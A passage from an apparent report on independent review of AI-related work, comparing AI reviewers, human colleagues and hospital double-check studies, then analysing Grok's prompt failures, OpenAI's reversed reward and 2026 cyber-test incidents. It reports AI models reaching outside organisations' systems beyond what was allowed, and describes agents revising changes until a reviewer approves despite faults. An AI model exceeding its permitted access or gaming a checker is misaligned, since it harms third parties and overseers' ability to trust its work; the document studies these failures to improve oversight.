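All four methods missed more than 70% of the planted errors. If a fresh session also missed 73% of the five faults left after the author's recheck, about 3.6 would remain, compared with 2 after the hypothetical second person, who misses 40%. The real result could be worse, because Song's errors had not been through an author's recheck, which tends to remove the easy ones. Song's pieces were also separate examples, whereas a reviewer of a real project has to work out how a change affects the rest of the system. The result could be better with a newer model or a prompt written for one kind of fault.

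For planned work, if the team would ask a model for a review anyway, it is therefore sensible to do so in a fresh session. This requires one extra session, and Song's results suggest that it is better than asking the original session to look again, though they do not show that it can replace a colleague.

### Using another model or another company's model

An AI reviewer from another company may have different training data and therefore different weaknesses, but neither Song nor Tsui compared a reviewer from the author model's own company with one from elsewhere. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026) warns that using a second model does not in itself establish independence.

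Decades ago, engineers tried a similar idea with people by having programmers write the same program separately, hoping the versions would fail on different inputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts how Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 independently written programs and found that their failures were correlated. Eckhardt and Lee had already proposed that such correlations arise because some inputs are difficult for everyone.

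Two AI reviewers could have the same trouble without sharing any training data. Suppose that half of all faults are easy, so that each reviewer misses 10% of them, and the other half are hard, so that each misses 70%. Each reviewer misses 40% on average. The chance that both miss a fault is:

(0.10 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.70) ÷ 2 = 0.25

The first reviewer misses 40% of faults and 25% get past both reviewers, so the second misses 62.5% (0.25 ÷ 0.40) of the faults that the first missed. Shared training data would raise this figure.

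The same arithmetic suggests that a second reviewer is more useful when the faults that are hard for one reviewer are easy for the other. The chance that both miss a fault then falls to 0.10 × 0.70, or 7%, and the second reviewer misses only 17.5% of the faults the first missed, compared with 40% under complete independence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* credits Littlewood and Miller with showing that deliberately different methods can, in principle, do better than independence.

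A team that can run two automated checks should therefore prioritize using different methods over using tools from different companies. In the reward-code example, a test written by someone else would catch the reversed harm scale whenever it ran, while two language models might both accept the engineer's comment that 5 means most harmful. But a model might notice a contradictory sentence in a system prompt that no test covers.

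The evidence supports a cautious ranking:

- A fresh session probably has a lower conditional miss rate than a repeated review in the same session, but may be no better than a single review there.
- Another model may lower the rate further, and another company's model may lower it more, but hard faults will still keep it above the model's average miss rate.
- A check that works in a different way could lower it most, provided that it is strong where the author and the other reviewer are weak.

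### Who the author is when an agent writes the change

Suppose the engineer tells a coding agent to increase the penalty for harmful answers, then carefully reads the code the agent writes. DO-178C calls for a person other than the developer, and one could argue that the agent is the developer and the engineer is the second person.

This is partly true. The engineer did not write the code, so they bring a separate view to faults such as the agent editing the wrong file or ignoring half the instruction, and may well notice them.

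But if the engineer wrongly told the agent that 5 means most harmful, the code will follow that instruction and the engineer will find it correct. The same misinterpretation then affects both the change and its verification, which independence should prevent. In 1976, the American nuclear regulator similarly advised against letting anyone who had established the inputs for a part of a design verify that part. The engineer who directs an agent is therefore the change's author, and is verifying their own work when they read the result.

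An invented example shows how much the distinction could matter. Suppose an agent's changes contain ten faults, six from the agent's slips and four from the engineer's misunderstandings. The engineer catches 60% of the slips but only 10% of the misunderstandings, so six faults remain. A colleague who catches 60% of both leaves four. If agents make fewer slips as they improve, a growing share of the remaining faults will come from the engineer's misunderstandings, and the engineer's review will become a weaker substitute for the colleague's.

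The colleague has to read the specification as well as the engineer's instructions. A colleague who checks the code only against those instructions will confirm that the agent followed them, but may not notice if the engineer misunderstood the specification.

The problem is worse if the agent also writes the tests. LDRA describes a similar problem in projects where tools generate code from an engineer's model of the system and then verify the code against that model. The code can match the model and still have what LDRA calls "polarity issues" with the real world, such as a control that works in reverse. Likewise, if the agent derives both the code and the tests from one mistaken instruction, the tests will match the code and repeat its mistake.

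Some agents start work without a specific request, for example by looking for slow code each night. An engineer who reviews the resulting changes has done little to shape them, and so comes closer to being an independent verifier. But the engineer who set up the agent and chose its goals may still share a misunderstanding with it, so a small team would do better to have someone else review those changes.

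### Who decides what to do about a finding

A human reviewer can refuse a change, but an AI reviewer usually gives its findings to the author. In Song's experiment, a fresh session reported an average of 4.5 problems in each piece of work, of which 1.4 matched a planted error. Some of the other 3.1 may have been real faults, but an author would have to sort through all of them.

An author who misunderstands the change is badly placed to judge a reviewer's warnings about it. The engineer who believes that 5 means most harmful may dismiss a correct warning about the scale as another false alarm. If a reviewer finds 27% of the faults and authors wrongly dismiss one in three of those findings, the review leads them to fix only 18% of the faults.

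An engineer can also run the review again. Suppose a reviewer objects to a certain faulty change in 60% of runs. An engineer who tries up to three times and stops at the first approval will get one about 78% of the time, if the runs are independent. The engineer may sincerely believe that the earlier objections were mistaken. A coding agent told to keep revising until the reviewer approves may likewise find a version that passes but still contains the fault. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) identifies a new problem for independent verification, which combines a producer that optimises against its own evaluator with a verifier that may share the producer's failure modes.

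IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying systems and software, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. Another company's model may offer some technical independence, but it offers no managerial or financial independence if the developer whose change it reviews writes its prompt, chooses when to run it and can cancel the subscription.

*Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* describes one way to limit this problem. A small language model only proposes candidates, and separate software verifies them and decides whether to release them, without using the model's confidence in its answer. However, the system accepts the facts its user supplies without validating them, so a mistaken belief about the harm scale could still get through.

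*Builder, Defender, Breaker* sets a reasonable limit on this view. A tool or AI reviewer can provide independence for the kinds of fault that a different or deterministic check covers. It cannot decide what the specification should require, take responsibility for the result, or be relied on to halt an automated process when every check inside that process may be compromised. On this account, a tool could replace the colleague who checks that a configuration file contains only permitted network addresses, but not the colleague who asks whether the model should have network access at all.

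Supporters can fairly reply that human reviewers will not keep up with what agents produce. The colleague who had two hours a week to review 20 changes could spend six minutes on each. If agents triple the number of changes, that falls to two minutes, barely enough to read a long change once. At that pace, a fresh session that finds a quarter of the faults might do as well as the colleague.

The team could have the AI reviewer examine all 60 changes and send the 12 that look most dangerous to the colleague, who would have ten minutes for each. But the AI reviewer would then be the only check on the other 48 after the author's own, so any fault it missed in them would go into the product.

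## How much a second person catches that the author misses

Whether that colleague is worth waiting for depends on the conditional miss rate, the share of the author's missed faults that the second person also misses. The examples have mostly assumed an invented figure of 40%. If the real rate is nearer 90%, the strict view makes teams wait for a check that catches few of those faults. If it is nearer 10%, a team that lets authors verify their own work saves a few minutes but forgoes a check that would catch most of what they miss. The best evidence comes from hospitals, many of which require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient gets them. Researchers have compared this with a check by one nurse.

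### One nurse or two

The largest trial, published by Kruse and colleagues in 1992, took place in an Australian assessment and rehabilitation unit for older patients. One ward switched partway through from two nurses checking each dose to one, another switched from one to two, and a third used two throughout. Over 46 weeks and 129,234 doses, the researchers counted 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two, so the second nurse prevented about one error in every 1,160 doses. Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer (2018), in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, report that Kruse and colleagues doubted whether so small an effect mattered clinically.

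The ratio of the two rates is more useful to a software team than the difference. Two nurses let through 71% as many errors as one nurse did. If the first nurse checked equally well in both arrangements, the second missed about 71% of the errors the first had missed.

Koyama and four colleagues give several reasons to distrust the trial figures in their review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019). The trial's researchers took the errors from patients' charts and incident reports, and some kinds were recorded only if a nurse chose to report them. Error rates also fell in every ward during the trial, perhaps because the staff knew that someone was counting errors. Other studies have found errors in 20% to 25% of doses, around 70 to 80 times the rate in this trial. Definitions differ, but the trial probably recorded only a small fraction of the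 errors.

The review found 13 relevant studies published up to October 2018 and rated three of them good. Only two of those three compared error rates, with different results. In a Finnish hospital, where observers watched 1,058 doses, the odds of an error were less than half as high when two nurses checked. But the doses weren't randomly assigned to one nurse or two, so the double-checked ones may have differed in other ways. The other study, a simulation, found no statistically significant benefit. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients, and Koyama and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient to recommend how, when or even whether hospitals should double-check.

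Some weaker studies show how easily such a comparison can mislead. In a trial with 5,238 insulin injections, double checking appeared to cut the odds of an error by 28%, but the benefit was no longer statistically significant once the analysts allowed for the same nurse giving many injections. The researchers also counted errors from anonymous self-reports in the double-checked group but from medical records in the other group, so mistakes that nurses didn't report made double checking look more effective.

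Another hospital, in the Australian state of Victoria, changed its policy on double checking and compared seven months under each policy. Staff reported four errors in one period and five in the other, far too few to show which policy was safer. Semple and Roughead (2009), in *Medication safety in acute care in Australia*, say the four errors occurred under single checking, whereas Koyama and colleagues say they occurred under double checking.

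In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American organisation that advises hospitals, accepts that good studies are lacking but argues for using independent double checks judiciously. This is a fair reading of weak evidence, since a study too small to detect a benefit does not show that there is none. ISMP's position also gives little support to requiring a second reviewer for every change.

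### Errors that a comparison reveals

*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) reports the simulation that Koyama and colleagues rated good. Forty-three pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses treated a simulated patient. Some pairs had to give insulin, which hospital policy required two nurses to check, and the others had to give midazolam, a sedative that only one nurse had to check. The researchers planted a wrong drug and a wrong dose in each scenario.

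Every pair in the double-check group noticed the wrong drug, compared with 54% of the single-check group. Only 33% of pairs noticed the wrong dose, compared with 9% of the single-check group. Both groups caught the wrong drug far more often than the wrong dose, though the samples were small and nurses may be warier of insulin than of midazolam.

Pfeiffer (2020) helps explain this by distinguishing checking from critical thinking. Checking means comparing information from two or more sources, such as a prescription and the label on a bag. Deciding whether the prescription itself makes sense takes critical thinking, although hospitals often call that double checking too. Catching the wrong dose in the simulation took critical thinking, because the nurses had to realise that the order did not suit the patient's weight. Comparing the syringe with a mistaken order would not reveal the error, because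 the two would match.

A second person could catch or miss the reversed harm scale from the previous section, depending on what they have to compare. A colleague who compares only the reward code with the engineer's description of it will find that they agree. If the colleague also has the raters' instructions, they can easily see that the instructions don't match the code.

### Independent and primed checks

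In an independent check, the second person works out or reads the answer without hearing it from the first, whereas in a primed check the second person confirms an answer the first has supplied. If a nurse holds up a syringe and asks a colleague, "Five milligrams of morphine, all right?", the colleague will tend to see what the question suggested. An engineer primes a reviewer in the same way by writing "increases the penalty for harmful answers" above a change and asking for approval.

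Hospitals that require independent checks rarely get them. In 2016, trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses. The hospital's policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. It included detailed instructions for checking independently and a warning not to share information beforehand. Nurses checked 36 of these doses independently and 3,296 after sharing information that could prime the second nurse. For the other 231, they left out part or all of the check.

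The observers recorded what each nurse gave, and a reviewer compared this with the patient's records without knowing how many people had checked the dose. There were 72 errors per 100 doses after a double check and 71 per 100 without a complete one. After adjusting for differences between the nurses, patients and wards, the data were compatible with double checking doing anything from reducing the odds of an error by 35% to increasing them by 21%. Almost all the checks were primed, so the result is evidence against double checking as these nurses practised it, but it doesn't show how well an independent check would have worked.

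For the other 1,577 doses, a double check was optional, and nurses asked for one about a quarter of the time. Double-checked doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 when one nurse checked alone. The nurses who asked tended to be less experienced and were less often multitasking. Perhaps people know when they need help, and a colleague pays more attention when someone is unsure than when a rule requires the check. But these nurses may also have made fewer errors anyway because they were less often multitasking.

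Koyama and colleagues found no hospital study that compared error rates after independent and primed checks. In the simulation by Douglass and colleagues, nurses who checked independently found both planted errors more often, but so few pairs took part that this is only suggestive. They also doubt that independence is ever complete in practice, because the second nurse knows whose work it is and may trust it accordingly. In a team of three, removing the author's name from a change would not help much, because everyone would recognise whose it was.

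### A trial of independent checking

*Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomised trial published in March 2026, addressed the main weakness of the earlier work by having nurses check separately. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals took part in 41 two-hour simulations. Each pair used both single and independent double checking, in random order, and the nurses had 640 chances in total to detect a planted error.

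Nurses checking alone detected 66.3% of the errors, and two nurses checking independently detected 77.7%. After adjustment, the pairs detected 11% more. They also took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

All of the benefit came from nurses with at least five years of experience, whose detection rate rose from 63.2% to 82.5%. Among less experienced nurses, the rate fell from 73.0% to 67.0%, although a drop of that size could easily be due to chance.

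The table lists this trial with the earlier comparisons. The last column is the number of errors that got past two people divided by the number that got past one. This ratio equals the conditional miss rate only if the first person checks equally well in both cases.

| Comparison | Errors that got past one person | Errors that got past two | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian wards, 1992 | 2.98 per 1,000 doses | 2.12 per 1,000 doses | 71% |
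| Simulated patient, wrong drug | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Simulated patient, wrong dose | 91% | 67% | 73% |
| Sydney wards, required check | 71 per 100 doses | 72 per 100 doses | 101% |
| Sydney wards, optional check | 37 per 100 doses | 29 per 100 doses | 78% |
| 2026 trial, all nurses | 33.7% | 22.3% | 66% |
| 2026 trial, experienced nurses | 36.8% | 17.5% | 48% |
| 2026 trial, early-career nurses | 27.0% | 33.0% | 122% |

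Most of the ratios are well above the 40% in the invented example, where five faults survive the author's recheck and a second person leaves two. The second person would leave 3.3 at the ratio for all nurses in the 2026 trial, and 2.4 at the ratio for experienced nurses. A human reviewer's advantage over an AI reviewer is then smaller than it appeared in the earlier arithmetic.

If two nurses each missed 33.7% of the errors and their misses were unrelated, 11.4% of the errors would get past both. The pairs missed about twice that. In the nuclear industry's formula for linked failures, this is a dependence of 0.49, almost exactly the handbook's "high" level. The nurses checked separately, so the extra misses presumably come partly from shared assumptions and errors that were hard for everyone to catch.

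The first checker may also have tried less hard. A ratio above 100% cannot be a conditional miss rate, because the second person cannot miss more faults than the first has left. Unless the ratio is due to chance, the first checker must have done worse than someone checking alone. In the trial, early-career nurses detected 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers, a sign of what psychologists call social loafing.

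Google reports the opposite among its engineers, who take a little more care when someone else will read their code. Both could be true, since a programmer's name stays attached to a change for years while a nurse's check is over in minutes. But a small team should not assume that authors will check their own work just as carefully when they expect a review. If an engineer who expects a review misses seven of ten faults instead of five, and the reviewer misses 66% of those seven, 4.6 faults remain, barely fewer than the five that the more careful engineer would miss working alone.

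### How often the second check happens

These comparisons matter only if the second person actually does the check. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of why nurses do or do not carry it out. Nurses double-checked between about half and almost all of the doses that required it. The obstacles included interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a second nurse. Some nurses also skipped the check deliberately when they thought the risk was low or trusted their own and their colleagues' accuracy.

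Hospital wards run short of second checkers even with many nurses, so a company of three should expect regular shortages. Zhao and colleagues recommend requiring independent checks mainly in higher-risk situations and providing the staff and time to carry them out. This fits the view that checks should be more independent when the possible harm is greater.

In the survey *Medical error in neonatal units*, Italian units that double-checked the preparation of only the most dangerous drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that checked every drug. Selective checking probably did not cause the difference, because units with no second check should then have done even worse, and they did not differ significantly from units that checked everything. Units that check only dangerous drugs may use more of those drugs, or report errors more openly.

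A second person's check can leave out the hardest step. In a British children's hospital, observers watched nurses give 2,000 doses and recorded 15 steps of each double check. Nurses completed 11 of the steps at least 90% of the time, but independently worked out the dose only 30% of the time. Working out the dose takes the most thought, and it is the step where a second person could catch a misunderstanding. The equivalent in code review would be a colleague who confirms that the tests pass and the names are clear but never works out what score an answer should get.

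*Opioid Room of Horrors* describes another simulation, in which hospital staff performed a median of one of the seven items in a double check. They still identified or avoided a median of six of eight planted errors and hazards, so skipping the formal procedure did not mean they were careless.

A second person catches less under pressure. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* covers emergencies in which nurses had to prepare drugs quickly for a child. There were 29 errors that the double check could still have stopped, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases the nurses had discussed the step that was wrong and still missed the mistake. A check could fail in the same way when a solo developer wakes a friend at night to review an urgent chatbot fix.

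People who rely on double checks still tend to be confident in them. Schwappach and colleagues surveyed 274 cancer nurses in three Swiss hospitals, and 92% thought the extra safety justified the resources. But 28% said the check was often a superficial routine, and 45% said both people sometimes made the same mistake. 15% admitted sometimes relying too much on the second person, while 30% said some of their colleagues did.

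### Authors and reviewers in software

Software has better records of what authors find in their own work. In the Personal Software Process, a training method devised by Watts Humphrey, programmers log every defect they make and review their own code before they compile or test it. Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed several hundred programs written this way. Programmers who read no more than 200 lines an hour found more than half of the defects in their code and nearly two thirds of those in their designs.

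The earlier examples assumed that authors miss half of their own faults, which is therefore reasonable for someone who reviews slowly and keeps records. Authors may miss more than half of safety-relevant faults, however, because the programs studied were short training exercises and many of the defects were slips, such as a missing bracket, that a compiler would have found anyway.

Inspection by a group can find more. In 1976, Michael Fagan of IBM described how a small team with a trained moderator works through a program line by line. In one project at the insurer Aetna, inspections found 82% of the errors that came to light before acceptance testing ended. This figure does not measure how much a colleague catches that the author misses, because the author was one of several inspectors and the 82% included easy faults that a careful author might have found alone.

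Bacchelli and Bird (2013) studied everyday code review at Microsoft, where developers and managers named finding defects as their main reason for doing it. In a sample of 570 review comments, only about one in seven concerned a defect, and most of those were minor. Reviewers more often suggested ways to make the code clearer. These figures don't show how many defects reviewers missed, but they suggest that a team can review code actively and still rarely find a dangerous fault.

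Reviewers are much more likely to find a problem when they are asked to look for that kind of problem. Braz and colleagues (2022) gave 150 developers a change that contained a security vulnerability. Asking them to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to find it, and a security checklist added no significant further benefit. Such a request resembles priming, but it gives the reviewer a question without suggesting the answer. Asking a colleague "Could this change make a harmful answer score higher?" would direct their attention to the reward code in the same way.

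The number of faults a second person finds is a poor measure of the share they miss. *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019), a Patient Safety Solutions newsletter, reports that second checks in community pharmacies found errors in 2.6% to 4.2% of cases, and that about half of these errors were potentially significant. This is close to the 3 faults per 100 changes that the second person catches in the invented example. But a pharmacy that finds 3 errors in 100 prescriptions may have missed 1 or 20. To find out, someone would have to plant errors or recheck every prescription by a better method.

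### Finding one's own mistakes

Experiments on proofreading support the common belief that people are worse at checking their own work than other people's. Daneman and Stainton (1993) had university students look for errors in essays, and the students found fewer in those they had written themselves. Writers know what a sentence should say, so they read that instead of what is on the page.

Familiarity with the work only partly explains why authors miss their own misunderstandings. David Woods (1984) studied experienced nuclear crews in 99 simulated emergencies. The crews noticed about half of the errors they made in carrying out intended actions. Operators who misjudged the state of the plant never noticed their mistake, and only someone who came to the situation fresh corrected it. This supports the earlier suggestion that authors will find their typing errors more reliably than their misconceptions.

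It also limits how much a delay can help. After a night's sleep an engineer may have forgotten the exact wording of a line and so read it more accurately, but will probably still believe that 5 means most harmful. The manager in the windscreen accident kept his mistaken belief even after handling the correct bolts the next night.

Changing the method of checking is more promising because it can bring in information that contradicts a mistaken belief. Koyama and colleagues report that in 12 rural American hospitals, 9 of 10 errors in preparing and giving drugs reached the patient when two nurses checked, 16 of 23 when one did, and 4 of 12 when the nurse scanned a bar code. The numbers are tiny and the wards were not comparable, so they don't show that two nurses are worse than one. But the scanner takes the drug's identity from the package, not from anyone's memory. Similarly, an engineer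 working alone could run the new reward code on ten answers whose ranking is obvious from the raters' instructions.

The hospital studies compared checking by two people with an ordinary check by one person. No experiment described here compared a second person's check with a full, separate reinspection that the author does under a procedure.

### When the second check fails too

In August 1993 engineers replaced a flap on the right wing of an Airbus A320 registered as G-KMAM. To make room for the work, they put four of the wing's spoilers into maintenance mode. Spoilers are panels on top of the wing that rise to reduce its lift, and in this mode they no longer respond to the pilots. The engineers did not fit the collars and flags that should have marked the spoilers' condition, the next shift did not get a clear account of it, and nobody reset the spoilers.

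The rules required an independent check of the flying controls. The engineers who carried it out did not notice that the four spoilers failed to move when they commanded a roll to the right, and the pilots also missed this when they checked the controls before departure. When the aircraft took off from Gatwick on 26 August, it rolled to the right without any command. The crew kept control and landed back at the airport 37 minutes later.

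The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch found that the engineers had not fully understood how the spoilers worked, partly because they were used to other types of aircraft. A second engineer with the same experience was unlikely to correct this. The airline had also given its pilots no suitable procedure for checking the controls. Anyone who knew what response to look for could have seen that it was missing, so a written statement of what each control should do might have helped more than a fourth person.

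A whole layer of checking can miss an error, as happened at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. The plant's two reactor units were largely mirror images. In 1981 the owner discovered that engineers had used the wrong unit's diagram when calculating how equipment in the first unit would withstand an earthquake. The regulator had licensed that unit for low-power operation only days before, and it suspended the licence that November.

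The plant had a quality assurance programme with audits. According to the NRC's *Design Verification Programs* (1989), such programmes had failed to find design errors at some plants because the auditors checked only the process, not the technical content. An auditor could confirm that one engineer had signed a calculation, a second had checked it and both had used approved forms, without asking whether the diagram was for the right reactor.

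The NRC responded by asking plants that were close to receiving a licence to get technical reviews from outside organisations. Plants with more time could use their own staff, as long as nobody reviewed their own work and the reviewers were independent of the project's costs and schedule. The reviewers thoroughly examined one or more important systems, starting with whether the design's inputs and assumptions were valid. If they found an error, they asked whether it was isolated or a sign of a wider weakness, and looked for the same problem elsewhere in the plant.

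The software equivalent of the old audits is a report that every change to the reward code was approved by someone other than its author. That report could be accurate even if the harm scale is reversed.

### How far this applies to AI work

The hospital figures don't measure how well engineers review AI code. A nurse makes the same short check many times a shift, usually with a prescription to compare against, while an engineer may see a particular kind of change only once, with no written statement of the right answer. A reviewer of reward code is therefore more like the nurses checking a wrong dose, most of whom missed it, than those checking a wrong drug.

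Other differences favour the software reviewer. The nurses had to decide within minutes, but a code reviewer can read the code the next day, run it on examples and return to a doubtful line.

The simulations also don't test how well people catch their own mistakes. Researchers planted the errors, so the first nurse in the 2026 trial was looking for someone else's mistakes and had no misunderstanding of their own to defend. An engineer rechecking a change based on their own false belief does have one. The gain from a second person could therefore be larger in a software team than in the trial, provided the author has not already explained the change to that person.

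When planning, a small team might assume that a competent colleague who checks independently will miss half to three quarters of the faults that a careful author missed, and that one who approves a change based on the author's description will miss nearly all of them. The first range is a judgement based on the better hospital comparisons, and measurements on AI code could raise or lower it. In the invented example, an independent check would leave 2.5 to about 3.8 of the five faults undetected.

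Even a modest reduction in errors may be worth more to an AI team than to a hospital ward. Koyama and colleagues put the share of medication errors that injure a patient at about 1% to 4%, and each error usually affects one person. A fault in a refusal classifier can affect every user until someone finds it.

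## Whether independent review would have stopped known AI failures

Hospital trials give only indirect evidence of how much a second person would catch in AI work. Some AI developers have described their own failures in enough detail to assess more directly whether a reviewer would have prevented them. The table covers five of these failures and uses "not disclosed" for details that the developer's published account leaves unclear.

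| Failure | What was wrong | Who is known to have checked it | How long it lasted | Type of review failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | A new instruction shielded Elon Musk and Donald Trump from criticism | Nobody | Not disclosed | Review absent |
| Grok, May 2025 | A new instruction dictated a response on a political topic | Not disclosed, but the change avoided the usual review | Less than two days | Review bypassed |
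| Grok, July 2025 | A code update revived old instructions | Not disclosed | 16 hours | Review unknown but insufficient |
| GPT-2 research at OpenAI, 2019 | A reorganisation of the code reversed the reward | Not disclosed | One training run | Review unknown but insufficient |
| Security tests by Irregular, 2026 | Test machines that should have been sealed off could reach the internet | Not disclosed, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the fault | Anthropic's cases began in January and came to light in July; Meta has not disclosed a duration | Review unknown but insufficient |

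### Two edits to Grok's prompt

In February 2025 an employee of xAI, Musk's AI company, added a line to the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, instructing it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Co-founder Igor Babuschkin said the employee had thought the change would help and had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI removed the line after several users, who could read the prompt, pointed it out.

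A colleague would very probably have objected to the line, since strangers did. But the line did exactly what the employee wanted, so besides verifying that it worked, the colleague would have had to ask whether it suited a chatbot that Musk advertised as "maximally truth-seeking".

Babuschkin took the episode as a sign that publishing the prompt worked. It did work as a kind of delayed verification, although nobody was assigned to read the prompt and there was no deadline. Publication also covers only changes to the prompt, which is one of several ways to change a chatbot. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Grok's answers about Musk and Trump remained softer after xAI removed the line. In April, Grok still did not repeat its earlier criticism, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. Further training could explain this, but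 xAI did not give a cause.

At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, someone changed the prompt again, this time to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player. xAI said in a statement reproduced by VentureBeat that the person had circumvented its existing review process for prompt changes. By the evening of 15 May, xAI had reversed the edit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). xAI did not name the person or explain how they had avoided the review.

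Almost any reviewer would have stopped xAI's prompt edit, so a more careful one would have made no difference. xAI needed a system that blocked the release of unreviewed prompts. Two-party review enforced by software might have done this, unless the person who made the edit also had administrator rights to switch it off.

The edit may also have affected Grok's answers on other topics. On 15 May Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that this was a side effect, because Grok had reportedly received instructions to distrust "mainstream narratives". The evidence for those instructions came from Grok itself, and xAI did not confirm the connection.

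### Old instructions revived by a code update

The third Grok failure began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, when xAI updated code that fed into Grok, not the prompt itself. The update brought back instructions that the company had stopped using, and Grok posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI took the chatbot offline, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

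xAI blamed three of the revived lines. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human without repeating what the post had already said. The company said these lines made Grok reinforce the views in a thread, including hate speech.

xAI did not say whether anyone had reviewed the update. A reviewer who read only the altered code might have missed the fault, because the old instructions could have been stored in a file that the update did not touch. Comparing the complete instructions that Grok received before and after the update would have made the extra lines obvious.

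Even then, the reviewer would have had to recognise the lines as dangerous. Each could pass for harmless style advice, and xAI's staff had to run experiments to identify which ones were responsible. A reviewer who knew that the company had withdrawn the lines would have had good reason to object. Without that knowledge, the reviewer would have done better to test the updated chatbot on a few hateful posts.

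### Whether xAI kept its promises

In February xAI simply removed the line. After the May incident it announced three remedies, and the July failure gives some evidence on each.

| Remedy announced in May 2025 | Evidence from the following weeks |
|---|---|
| Publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code | xAI had posted them by 19 May and was publishing a new version in July |
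| Prevent employees from changing the prompt without review | Unclear, because the July fault came through a code update and xAI did not say who had reviewed it |
| Have a monitoring team on duty at all hours | Staff noticed the July fault in the morning, although it had begun the night before |

Outsiders could easily confirm only the first remedy. The second may have been in force in July without applying to the update, if xAI's rule covered edits to the prompt but not to the code that determined which instructions Grok received.

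The monitoring team either was not yet working at night or failed to notice the posts for several hours. Sixteen hours from 11 p.m. is 3 p.m., so if xAI's account uses Pacific time throughout, Grok stayed online for at least three hours after staff noticed the problem. They spent some of the day working out which lines were to blame, but they could have switched the chatbot off without knowing this.

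After the July failure, xAI said it had removed the old code and refactored the entire system. Refactoring, which means reorganising code without intending to change what it does, can introduce new faults, as OpenAI had found six years earlier.

### A reversed reward at OpenAI

Ziegler, Stiennon, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an early language model, on people's choices between pieces of text. For one task, the people, known as labellers, chose the most positive and happy of four continuations of a passage. Training then raised a score with two parts:

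score = *r* − *β* × *d*

Here *r* is the reward, a prediction of how much the labellers would like the text, and *d* measures how far the model has drifted from its original use of language. The number *β* sets how heavily the score penalises drift. Without this penalty, a model can earn high rewards with text that no longer reads like English.

A refactor reversed the sign of the reward. On its own, this would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. This description fits a bug that reversed the whole score and then reversed the penalty again, restoring the penalty's original sign. The table uses invented values, with *β* at 0.5, to show the effect on three kinds of text.

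| Text | *r* | *d* | Correct score | Whole score reversed | Penalty reversed again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent and cheerful | 2 | 1 | **1.5** | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Fluent and sexually explicit | −3 | 4 | −5 | 5 | **1** |
| Gibberish | −1 | 30 | −16 | **16** | −14 |

Bold marks the text that each version of the score favours. With both reversals, training pushed the model towards the fluent text that people liked least. The labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

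Ziegler and colleagues do not say whether anyone reviewed the refactor. The reversed signs were probably a slip, and a reviewer might have spotted them, although they are easy to miss among many rearranged lines. Running the old and new code on the same few examples would have been more reliable. A refactor should leave every score unchanged, so any difference would have revealed the fault.

The engineer who wrote the refactor could have made this comparison alone, because the right answers would have come from the old code and not from memory. That makes it an unusually good case for self-verification. The same check would not work for the edit in the opening example, where the engineer means to change the scores, so the old code can't show what the new ones should be.

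The researchers suggested a different remedy, which OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) also describes. Any labeller would have been able to halt the training, just as a Toyota factory worker who sees a problem can pull an "Andon cord" to stop the production line. The suggestion implies that labellers were reading the explicit text while the run continued. They could only rate it badly, and because the reward was reversed, their low ratings reinforced it. They were in a weaker position than the stores supervisor in the windscreen accident, who could at least tell the manager which bolts to use.

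Of the five failures, this one most resembles the opening example, because it involved eight authors and an overnight training run. Starting the run and checking the model before release turned out to be tolerable, because the researchers found the fault when they checked the finished model. The known harms were a wasted run and the text that the labellers had to read.

### Test machines that could reach the internet

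In July 2026 Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 security test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The tests measured how well the models could attack fictional targets on machines that were meant to be sealed off. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that its prompts told the models they had no internet access, but the machines were online. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the security company that supplied the test environment, had noticed the problem, which Anthropic blamed on a misunderstanding between them.

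Meta reported a similar incident in August. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of its models internet access. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites unnamed sources who said the model had also altered the affected company's internal systems. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) describes Meta's statement as "very brief and vague". Meta did not name the company or say who had checked the test environment.

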